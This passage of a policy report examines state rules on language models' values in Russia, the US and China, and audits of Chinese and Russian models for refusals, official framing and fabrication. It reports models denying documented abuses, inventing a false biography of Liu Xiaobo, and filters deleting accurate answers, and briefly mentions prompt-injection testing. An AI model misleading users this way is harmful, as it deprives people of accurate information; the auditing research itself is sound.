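The decree does not rank its values, so whoever writes the reference answer has to choose between them when they conflict. For example, a young man might ask a model how to apply for civilian service in place of conscription, a right that the Russian constitution grants to people whose convictions forbid military service. Clear instructions would respect his "rights and freedoms", but an examiner who cared most about "service to the Fatherland" might prefer the model to talk him out of applying.

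A test of "historical memory" might ask why the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany in 1939. A model could explain that Moscow wanted time to prepare for war, or begin with the secret protocol that divided Poland. Both answers can be accurate. If the reference answer mentions only Moscow's need for time, the test rewards the official framing, and a model could pass without refusing to answer any questions.

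In August 2026, officials and industry representatives were discussing a scheme in which several accredited laboratories would check models. A developer would first test its own model, then disclose the model's architecture and filtering mechanisms. A laboratory would check the developer's results and try to make the model break its own restrictions through prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in the text given to the model). The government and industry would jointly prepare a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing answers with the law and the official values. The digital ministry would make the final decision. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and FSTEC, which handles technical security and export control, would help write the criteria and carry out separate security checks on models for government systems.

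The government had not adopted the necessary resolution by the end of November. On 27 November the ministry published a draft for public discussion, with a planned start on 1 March 2027. The draft differs from the August scheme in two important respects. It names a single laboratory, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and it moves the final decision from the ministry to a government commission. According to Kommersant and Sostav, the procedure would run as follows:

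1. The developer tests its own model and sends the institute a description of its algorithms, components, training and computing equipment.
2. The institute examines the model through its API, the connection that lets outside software send it questions. The developer may not limit the number or content of the questions.
3. If the institute's finding is positive, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and seeks the security agencies' approval.
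4. The government commission on digital development decides, and the ministry enters the model in a register that is meant to be public.

TV Rain reports that the federal budget would pay for the examination, and that the institute would compare answers with reference data, partly using other AI models trained as graders. Such a grader has its own value specification. If its developers train it to mark down any criticism of the army, it will do so consistently, whether or not the decree supports that interpretation.

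The draft also provides for updating and publishing the test questions at most once a year. Publication would let outsiders see for the first time how the state interprets its seventeen values, but it would also let developers train their models on the questions. China's standard makes this harder by requiring new questions every month, although developers there write most of the questions themselves. The Russian institute has unlimited access to the model, so it could supplement the published set with its own questions.

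Yandex supports publishing the test data. In August, Kommersant reported that the company had presented a concept for the data to the government. Yandex denied this in RIA Novosti's *"Яндекс" рассказал о подготовке концепции проверки ИИ на духовные ценности* (2026), saying it had attended a working meeting with other companies and argued that the contents should be open. The company has an interest in knowing the questions in advance, but publication would also benefit independent researchers.

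Testing through an API does not show how a developer produces the right answers. A company that has built its product on Qwen could comply most quickly by adding a filter to its service. The institute may learn about the filter only from the model description that the draft requires.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be factually accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

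As an example of what it is meant to prevent, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, when users asked for pictures of them. Many people who disagree with Trump on most subjects would also count those pictures as errors. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "dogma" and objects to concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It thereby takes a side in a political and scientific dispute over whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains.

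In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from sellers, such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works. Sellers must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Under the order, a company can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive information such as model weights. The United States has no central examination like the one planned in Russia.

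Defenders of the order can argue that any buyer may specify what it buys, and that a company remains free to sell a different model to everyone else. The order also expresses reluctance to regulate private products. Critics can reply that no model is neutral on contested questions, so the official awarding the contract decides what neutrality means. Companies may also prefer to maintain a single model for all their customers, in which case the government's preferences would shape the model that everyone else uses too.

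The order meets part of this report's definition of an ideological requirement, because a benefit depends on how a model answers. Its content is harder to classify, because its demand for accuracy and disclosure imposes no doctrine, but its passages on diversity express an official view of what a model should avoid. Russia's list names the values that a model should uphold, and the Russian state appoints the examiner.

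### Ranking the rules by legal force

Ball and Hackemann, citing a report by the American organisation Freedom House, name Vietnam, Thailand, Belarus and Iran among the other countries where governments have intervened in language models or tried to develop their own in line with a political agenda. A government that trains its own model specifies the model's values directly and needs no law to make a developer comply. A country's presence on the list is therefore evidence of political ambition, but it does not establish that private developers there face a binding rule about their models' values.

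The rules whose legal form is clear differ mainly in what a developer loses by ignoring them:

| Rule | Legal force | Cost of not conforming |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | In effect a licence condition | The right to offer the service to the public |
| Russia's speech laws | General law, not specific to AI | Fines, blocking or criminal charges |
| Russia's Law No. 243-FZ, 2026 | Condition of state support | Support, state data and possibly reserved markets |
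| US Executive Order 14319, 2025 | Purchasing rule | Federal contracts |
| Russia's AI Ethics Code, 2021 | Voluntary code | No legal cost |

Russian AI companies may treat an optional test as compulsory because they depend on the state. Kuteynikov and Popovets observe that the four companies leading Russian development, Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, all rely on state licences, contracts and goodwill. Government-approved investors bought Yandex's Russian business in 2024. Such companies may start preparing their models before any official test questions exist.

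## Audits of Chinese models

Outsiders have to question a model to learn how it answers, because laws and standards describe only the answers a state wants. In an audit, researchers ask many models the same questions, sort the answers into types such as refusals and inaccurate accounts, and compare Chinese models with models from elsewhere.

Researchers auditing a model choose the questions, the language and how to access the model. They can use its public app, use an API or run its weights themselves. Running the weights avoids the provider's service filter. Asking each question many times helps because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Researchers then classify thousands of answers, usually with a keyword search or another language model acting as judge.

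Audits are much better at detecting differences between Chinese and American models than at explaining them. Chinese developers work under different laws, but they also have different training text, customers and budgets. Researchers cannot rebuild DeepSeek in another country to see which of these factors matter.

### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They wrote the questions in Chinese in June 2023, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu", and took the subjects from three sources:

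- events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, as earlier research had established
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022
- Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked one by one, before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015

Two of these sources record what the Chinese state has suppressed, so the list depends less than most on the researchers' own idea of a sensitive subject. Pan and Xu also marked 30 of the questions as less sensitive, including questions about Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 Revolution, China's charity law and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They used their own judgment, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each subject.

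Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in a new random order each time, though Baidu's Ernie Bot had fewer conversations. An answer counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with human and machine readers more than 90% of the time. It misses long deflections, so it probably understates how often a model withheld help.

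| Model | Year tested | Origin | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2023 | United States | 0 to 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | United States | 0% |

BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989, followed by ethnic minorities, protests and associations, religion, and sovereignty disputes such as the one over Taiwan, in that order. It seldom refused to discuss Chinese leaders, policies or historical disasters. Pan and Xu found a similar order in the other Chinese models. A model can answer a question about Mao Zedong by repeating a well-known official account, but there may be no such account of a village protest in 2011.

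The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals. Some models are wordier than others, so it is more informative to compare the same model's answers across the two sets of questions. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on the 30 less sensitive questions and about 405 on the full list, a drop of nearly a third. GPT-4's answers were only about 7% shorter on the full list.

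Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only about 8% of the time, within the non-Chinese range. BaiChuan's rate may understate its inaccuracy, because it refused most questions and so gave fewer answers that could be wrong.

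The inaccurate answers took three forms:

- **Refutation.** A Chinese model disputed the description of Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist, on the grounds that no official information in China identified him as one. It added that everyone should obey the law.
- **Avoidance.** In reply to a question about internet censorship, a model described a government that "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the national firewall.
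- **Fabrication.** The question about Liu Xiaobo introduced him as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. A Chinese model replied that he "is a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology".

The answer about the internet clearly reflects official framing. The answer about Liu is harder to interpret, because the Chinese government does not claim that he was a Japanese scientist. His name may have appeared so rarely in the training data that the model generated a false biography, as models often do for obscure people. Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse training data can cause such errors, but they still treat the answer as a sign of censorship because it makes correct information harder to obtain.

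### Rival explanations

Chinese models might refuse more because of their training data. Censors have spent decades removing certain subjects from the Chinese internet, while state media publish heavily. In one large collection of Chinese web pages, about 1.64% of documents resemble state-coordinated media, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*. If training data were the whole explanation, the models should refuse much less often in English.

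Pan and Xu therefore asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. All of these models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. This is evidence that the training text isn't the only cause, but it isn't conclusive. A model uses the same weights in both languages, so facts missing from its Chinese training text may also be missing from its English answers, unless its English training text supplied them.

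The difference between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. If it came from Chinese developers having less money or computing power, or customers who wanted something different, their models should have done badly on these questions as well. Weak technology also can't easily explain why a model discusses Deng Xiaoping but refuses to discuss Gao Yu.

The choice of those 30 questions doesn't rule out a lack of training text as the cause of the refusals. Pan and Xu checked the questions on a censored search engine, so they also cover the subjects on which Chinese training text is most plentiful. A model that refused whenever it had little training text on a subject would produce much the same pattern. One of their anecdotes is evidence against this explanation: DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, a well-known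 destination. Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao may have been the reason. If so, the model or a filter was reacting to a sensitive name rather than to a lack of training text.

The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models released afterwards. The foreign models changed little over the same period. This difference may be another sign that the rules increased refusals, but the comparison relies on one earlier model, whose developers may have been more permissive because of their academic background.

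Pan and Xu warn that their study compares existing models and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Their tests make it hard to attribute the refusals to technology or customers alone. The tests are less useful for separating the effects of AI rules from those of older censorship of the Chinese internet, since either could produce a model that avoids Gao Yu. The state would bear much of the responsibility in either case. A developer could, within weeks, stop training the model to refuse, but would need new text to supply missing knowledge.

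The Chinese models also differed from one another, with refusal rates ranging from 10% to 60%. Three of them were released under the same Interim Measures, but BaiChuan still refused nearly twice as often as Ernie Bot. Such differences would be expected when each developer has to interpret the prohibitions for itself.

### From refusal to official framing

More recent audits describe a different pattern, in which many Chinese models answer the question but use official framing.

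Yang and colleagues studied nine open-weight image models, seven of them Chinese, and recorded refusals and official framing separately. The main test used 200 photographs on ten subjects, including Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Each model described each photograph three times in Chinese and three times in English. With some further tests, this produced 21,708 answers. Two other language models judged every answer, and three human experts checked a sample of 200. The experts' majority view matched the models' judgments 89.2% of the time.

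The models included four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. With each generation, explicit refusals became less common and official framing more common. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open. The four models range from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest has a different architecture, so changes in Alibaba's policy may not be the only cause. They are also all small models from a single company.

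Chinese models used official framing more than the two foreign models, mainly on sensitive subjects. The 45 control pictures included political images that the Chinese government accepts, such as the standard portrait of Mao. If the Chinese models were just worse at describing photographs, they should have had similar problems with the controls.

Official framing was most common, at 36.5%, when the researchers gave a model the subject's name instead of a picture and asked it to introduce the subject. With some iconic images, it persisted even when they reduced the photograph to a silhouette. The models were evidently responding to the subject they recognised much more than to the details of the picture.

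Larger and newer models, except DeepSeek's latest, show a similar shift. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions for Vals AI, a model evaluation company. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while the other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions.

They did not always do so. When Ozerov asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it began its answer with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. The four models that leaned most towards Beijing were all Chinese, but a South Korean model, Solar Pro 4, leaned more towards Beijing than several Chinese ones, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less towards Beijing than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

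Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a test of 967 hand-picked questions in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) gives the main results. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. For the rest, they repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, so DeepSeek again seems to have relied on refusal more than its competitors.

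The Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions that did not concern China. In one exception, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States fairly even-handedly, then finished by defending China's approach to governing the internet, although the user had not asked about China.

In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* brought Qwen to a much wider public. It says that people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. It also describes research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and calls the model "programmed for censorship". Qwen's answers show that an account of the suppression is missing, but they cannot establish that somebody at Alibaba deliberately removed it, as "programmed"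 implies.

Another set of tests that month came from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs models. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, reports that nearly nine in ten of one Qwen model's answers on sensitive geopolitical subjects contained censorship, bias or official framing. The model denied the existence of forced labour camps for Uyghurs and deflected questions about Tiananmen Square. Hirundo combines denials and deflections in one figure, which makes the problem look uniform, although a user would experience the two quite differently.

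### Language, place and software

Ozerov found that Chinese models usually sound more official in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. Most American models showed the same pattern, but the differences were much smaller. Ozerov even found a small gap between Simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, which are common in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

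Yang and colleagues estimate that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A model that used official framing in 10% of its English answers would therefore use it in about 25% of its Chinese ones:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3} = \frac{0.25}{0.75}$$

The effect appeared in every model tested, including the two from outside China. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a similar finding for two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Chinese training text can probably explain the American results, at least in part. A state requirement on Chinese developers can't directly explain them, because it doesn't apply to American companies.

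*Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium, a French model, denied their existence in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, though there were only 10 answers in those languages. Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tribute in Chinese to the victims of Tiananmen, and sometimes cited Chinese law.

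This result differs from Aleph Alpha's, in which a smaller Mistral model gave balanced answers 92% of the time. The two tests used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But a European company could easily choose Mistral because of the 92% figure and then use it to answer customers in Chinese.

Ozerov suspected that models infer from the user's language which country's perspective to adopt, and tested this by adding a line to the system prompt that placed the model inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when that country was mainland China than when it was the United States. China's rules apply only to services for the mainland public, so a Chinese developer could have a reason to teach its model to treat mainland users differently. But a model may also learn from ordinary text to tell people what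 it expects they want to hear.

Ozerov then tested Chinese models inside "agent" software, which lets a model carry out longer tasks by using other programs. The models typically refused less often, endorsed official positions less often and leaned less towards Beijing overall. The reason is unclear. Both agent programs were built for coding, and perhaps their instructions make a political question look like a technical one. Tests of a chatbot can therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when used for office work.

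In some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's latest image model, also inserted official terms that users had not requested and that implied Taiwan is part of China. A user who asks for a report on semiconductor exports may well publish it without noticing the wording.

Most large audits use an API, so they miss what happens only in the app. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports a test of nine models, four of them Chinese, on feminism in China. The researchers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The app displayed the model's reasoning as it worked. DeepSeek found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports about account closures. Twice during the whole test, text appeared on the screen and then vanished, which researchers who received only the final text would have missed.

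Pan and Xu saw something similar when they tried the apps by hand. Ernie Bot answered certain questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the whole conversation then disappeared from the user's history. Users who repeatedly ask forbidden questions may also have their accounts suspended. Pan and Xu's refusal rates exclude all of this because they measure individual answers from the API.

### Answers about other countries

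Some Chinese models bring the Chinese government into answers about other countries, although China's rules, which ban content that harms China's image or unity, don't cover how a model should describe a country such as Estonia. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, describes a test that used the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights. Four Chinese models answered them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

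On sensitive subjects, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. In one answer about Australia's view of the international order, Kimi began with a sentence on Australia, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and the "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

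CEIAS found that answers depended far more on a question's subject than on the country it concerned. There was no clear difference between answers about China's friends and its rivals, or about democracies and dictatorships. Questions about cuisine and geography caused no problems, except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that the island is an inalienable part of China.

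Language had a large effect on three of the four models. For the ten most affected subjects, the table shows how often material about China displaced much or all of the answer.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS thinks China's rules are the likely cause. A model trained to treat "human rights" as a warning sign and respond with approved phrases could well produce the answer about Australia. But all four companies face the same rules, and their models behave very differently in English. The rules may create the incentive, with each company's training determining how far the effect spreads. The companies that run the models for OpenRouter may also add their own system prompts, which makes the cause harder to identify. CEIAS asked each question only once per model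 and language.

The Oxford study *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. It asked the models to judge each text on its content, without representing any country, and to reply only with "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

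| Voter | Resolutions supported |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% |
| Gemini | 88.5% |
| China | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% |

To compare a model with a country, Chupilkin first calculated how closely their votes agreed. Let opposition be −1, abstention 0 and support 1. If *m* is the model's vote, *c* is the country's vote and *N* is the number of resolutions on which both voted, the score is

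$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_{v=1}^{N}(m_v-c_v)^2}{4N}$$

Identical votes on a resolution score 1, opposite votes score 0, and an abstention paired with a vote for or against scores 0.75. By this measure, of the five permanent members of the Security Council, China was the one DeepSeek agreed with least and GPT-5 agreed with most in votes from this century.

A weakness of the score is that two voters who support nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they disagree on every controversial resolution. Chupilkin therefore used a second method, which places countries and models along a line and gives more weight to resolutions that separate the countries. On this line, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were nearest to Russia, and DeepSeek was nearest to France. All four models were farthest from the United States.

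Resolutions tend to state attractive principles, such as a right to food, and a government may vote against one for legal or strategic reasons that the text doesn't mention. A model that judges only the text will often vote yes, so voting like Russia doesn't mean that OpenAI's model holds Russia's political views. DeepSeek's many votes against may partly reflect a tendency to answer "oppose" when limited to one word. Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no could change their political answers substantially.

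Even so, Chupilkin's results are a reason not to infer a model's politics from its developer's nationality. DeepSeek refuses many questions about Chinese politics and inserts official slogans into answers about Estonia, but it voted against 997 of the 2,104 resolutions that China and Russia supported and the United States opposed. If its developers trained it to follow Beijing's line, that training did not make it consistently support Chinese foreign policy. Training aimed at certain subjects and phrases would better fit the refusals, the slogans and the votes.

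### How auditors reach their figures

Three tests of Qwen models from 2026 show how much results depend on the method. CEIAS reported significant insertion of Chinese material in about 14% of answers on its ten most affected subjects. Hirundo judged 46.6% of answers from a Qwen programming model to contain censorship, bias or propaganda. Interpretic AI, which also modifies models, judged 86.7% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers to be censored. The Hirundo and Interpretic AI figures come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

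All three figures may be correct, because the auditors tested different versions of Qwen and CEIAS asked mostly about other countries. Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu but counted only the 113 it considered politically sensitive. It also used a language model to look for censorship of any kind, while Pan and Xu searched for short apologies. Its 86.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek.

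Refusals are especially hard to score when an auditor wants to place every model on one scale. Ozerov uses a scale from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable) and lets readers decide how to count a refusal. That decision could change the score of a model that gave 100 answers, of which 60 were refusals, 30 criticised Beijing and 10 supported it.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Result |
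|---|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | (10 − 30) / 100 | −0.2 |
| Count each as +1 | (10 + 60 − 30) / 100 | +0.4 |
| Leave them out | (10 − 30) / 40 | −0.5 |

The same answers can make the model appear critical of China or favourable to it, depending on how refusals are counted. This choice hardly matters for a model that seldom refuses, but it could matter a great deal for DeepSeek. Counting a refusal as support makes sense if the concern is that users don't hear criticism, but it makes less sense as a description of the model's opinions.

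To set the direction of the scale, Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, presents the Chinese government positively from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favours government authority. Ozerov is admirably open about this standpoint, but the definition mixes several things. An official position can be true, and an answer that favours strict control of firearms might count as favouring government authority, although many liberal democrats would agree with it.

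"Balanced" is also hard to define. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha used four categories: a balanced explanation, the official Party position, evasion and refusal. None seems meant for an answer that gives only the critics' side. Claude Sonnet 5 was balanced in 70% of its answers and Mistral Small in 92%. The gap between these two Western models is almost as large as the range among the Chinese ones, which suggests that the test measures more than the influence of Chinese doctrine.

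Pan and Xu's test of accuracy is more robust here, because the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese nuclear scientist is false regardless of one's politics. But the test can miss answers that contain all the right facts and still present them in the government's terms.

Using models as judges adds another source of error. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judge every answer. Both judges found that Chinese models used more official framing, but the estimated difference ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 times depending on the judge. CEIAS used only Claude. If Claude is somewhat more favourable to Beijing in Chinese, it may have judged the Mandarin answers too leniently, in which case the true effect of language would be larger than the table suggests.

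The choice of questions can also exaggerate or hide a problem. A list made up entirely of famous taboos shows how a model handles taboos, but very little about ordinary use. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* bases its questions on a full copy of Wikipedia, partly to find out which other subjects might be affected. That should give a fairer picture of the model's overall behavior, though most encyclopedia articles have nothing to do with politics.

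### Who pays for the audits

Many of these auditors have something to gain. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, which have more reason to buy it if they distrust Chinese models. Hirundo and Interpretic publish modified versions of the models they criticise. LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) is a press release that reports growing political bias and announces the company's framework for measuring it. Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies and state that this did not influence their work.

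Other auditors have a political or national interest in the subject. *Controlling information in the age of AI* comes from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom. After RSF tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, its head of investigations called the current models a "state-of-the-art instrument for tight control over information". *Guided Intelligence* comes from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), whose job is to protect the country against foreign influence.

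In *Westliche Kritik hält Chinas KI-Aufstieg nicht auf*, an article for the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, 任 (2026) similarly argues that Western criticism of Chinese AI is motivated by a desire to protect Western suppliers from cheaper competitors. The article discusses copyright, privacy and security, but not the political audits. Some critics surely do have that motive, but it doesn't explain why a model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. Anyone who doubts that the model gave this answer can ask it again.

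Publishing the questions and answers is the best protection against bias from an auditor's interests. Pan and Xu released all 145 questions and their data, and Yang and colleagues released their judges' labels and reasons. But Chinese developers can now train their models on Pan and Xu's list, so a low refusal rate on those questions in 2027 could mean that the models have become more open, or only that they were trained to answer those questions.

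## Audits of Russian models

Researchers have tested Russian models much less than Chinese ones. One large study includes two Russian models, and most of the other tests used 7 to 21 questions. The latest dated test took place on 21 July 2026, five days before Putin signed the AI law, so this evidence cannot measure the law's effect.

The tests cover GigaChat, which is Sber's model, YandexGPT, and Alice, the popular assistant that Yandex builds on its own models.

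### Questions about 2,371 political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) prompted 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia with "Tell me about" followed by a name. The 2,371 names were those of politicians, diplomats, activists and military figures with Wikipedia pages in all six official languages of the United Nations. The researchers prompted each model in whichever of those languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

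The study distinguishes "hard" censorship (refusal) from "soft" censorship (omission). A second model identified refusals by comparing each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary, and Noels and colleagues then sorted the refusals into three kinds. An error refusal is a technical failure caused by moderation. A canned refusal repeats the same text word for word in answers about different people. Any other refusal counts as generated. Error and canned refusals suggest a filter, while generated refusals more probably come from the model's training.

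An omission occurs when a model leaves out something that at least 80% of the models mention about a person, such as an accusation of war crimes.

GigaChat refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% in English. YandexGPT refused 27.0% in Russian, 26.1% in Spanish, and between 11% and 15% in English and its remaining language. No other model exceeded about 11% in any language. The next table gives refusal rates by the figure's place of birth, with two Chinese models for comparison.

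| Born in | GigaChat | YandexGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 38.1% | 30.5% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Africa | 28.8% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Asia outside China | 21.3% | 28.2% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Latin America | 24.1% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| China | 15.8% | 21.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Other developed countries | 17.4% | 16.1% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| United States | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

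Both Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian politicians, and both had their highest refusal rates in Russian. But these rankings overstate how much the models singled out Russian politicians. GigaChat refused only a third more often about Russians than about Africans, whereas DeepSeek's refusal rate for Chinese figures was more than four times its rate for any other group. The Russian models seem to have avoided politics in general, and Russian politics slightly more.

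Noels and colleagues warn that some generated refusals may be harmless, because they sometimes only state that the model has no information about the person. This hardly affects the results for GigaChat, since almost all its refusals were canned. It matters more for YandexGPT, whose generated refusals were most common for Latin Americans (14.0%) and about half as common for Russians (7.2%), as one would expect if missing information were the cause. But its canned refusals were much more common for Russians (23.4%) than for Latin Americans (2.7%). Missing information is unlikely to explain that gap, since a Russian company's model should have at least as much information about Russian politicians as about Latin American ones.

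The study counted most of YandexGPT's refusals in Russian as generated, although an example in the study, which answers a question about Hunter Biden by pointing to Yandex's search engine, is plainly a stock text. The rule for identifying stock texts requires an exact match, so it may have missed those that varied slightly from one answer to the next.

The Russian models did not omit accusations against Russians unusually often. Among 47 Russian-born figures whom most models accused of some international crime, YandexGPT omitted a widely reported accusation for 2.1% (one person), GigaChat for 8.5% and GPT-4o for 23.4%. These figures come from answers in English and do not count refusals as omissions. If YandexGPT declined to discuss the most controversial Russians, its rate covers only the easier cases.

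### The war in Ukraine

Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, audited Alice along with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and published the results in January 2026. The European Union funded the work, and Policy Genome also offers custom audits. According to *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), each chatbot received seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine had secret bioweapon laboratories, and whether it staged the massacre at Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed civilians in early 2022.

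In Russian, Alice refused none of the questions and endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its answers. In English, it refused 86% of the same questions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that Alice's responses in Ukrainian were mostly refusals and pro-Kremlin answers.

Each 86% is six answers out of seven, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The contrast between the languages is harder to dismiss. If language made no difference and six refusals fell at random among the 14 English and Russian answers, the chance that all six would land in the same language is

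$$\frac{2\binom{7}{6}}{\binom{14}{6}} = \frac{14}{3003} \approx \frac{1}{215}$$

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because Russian law doesn't govern how a Chinese company trains its model. It was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers, for example by calling Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup". Russian-language text can evidently produce some official framing by itself. Alice's six out of seven suggests there was also another cause, though seven questions are too few to estimate the size of its effect.

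During the audit, Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. A factually correct answer appeared on the screen, but a refusal replaced it seconds later. *Censored AI*, an article by the Lithuanian civil-resistance group Respublica, quotes the deleted text: "there is no evidence that Ukraine organized the killings in Bucha".

Samokhodskyi concludes in *I tested Russia's AI* that the system "knows the truth" and "is programmed to hide it". This goes beyond the audit's stated aim, since the project's methods page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the audit does not seek to prove intent or infer causes. The screen recording is good evidence that a filter removed an accurate answer, but it doesn't explain why Alice made false claims in Russian instead of giving no answer. The scoring did not depend on one person, since Respublica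 reports that two independent evaluators marked all 126 responses.

Six months later, Alice was more forthcoming in English. On 21 July, Russia Matters, a site that covers US-Russian relations, put nine questions to Alice and four other chatbots for *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Alice answered six. It dated the war to Russia's attack of 24 February 2022, described the front as a stalemate, and called the conflict a war, although Russia's official term is "special military operation". It also mentioned that international legal analysis had characterised the use of force as "an act of aggression".

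Alice declined to answer the other three questions, which all asked who had started the war or who was responsible for it. It gave a stock reply ending "It is best I remain silent". One of these replies was in Russian, and when the tester replied "In English", Alice named Russia as the country that started the war.

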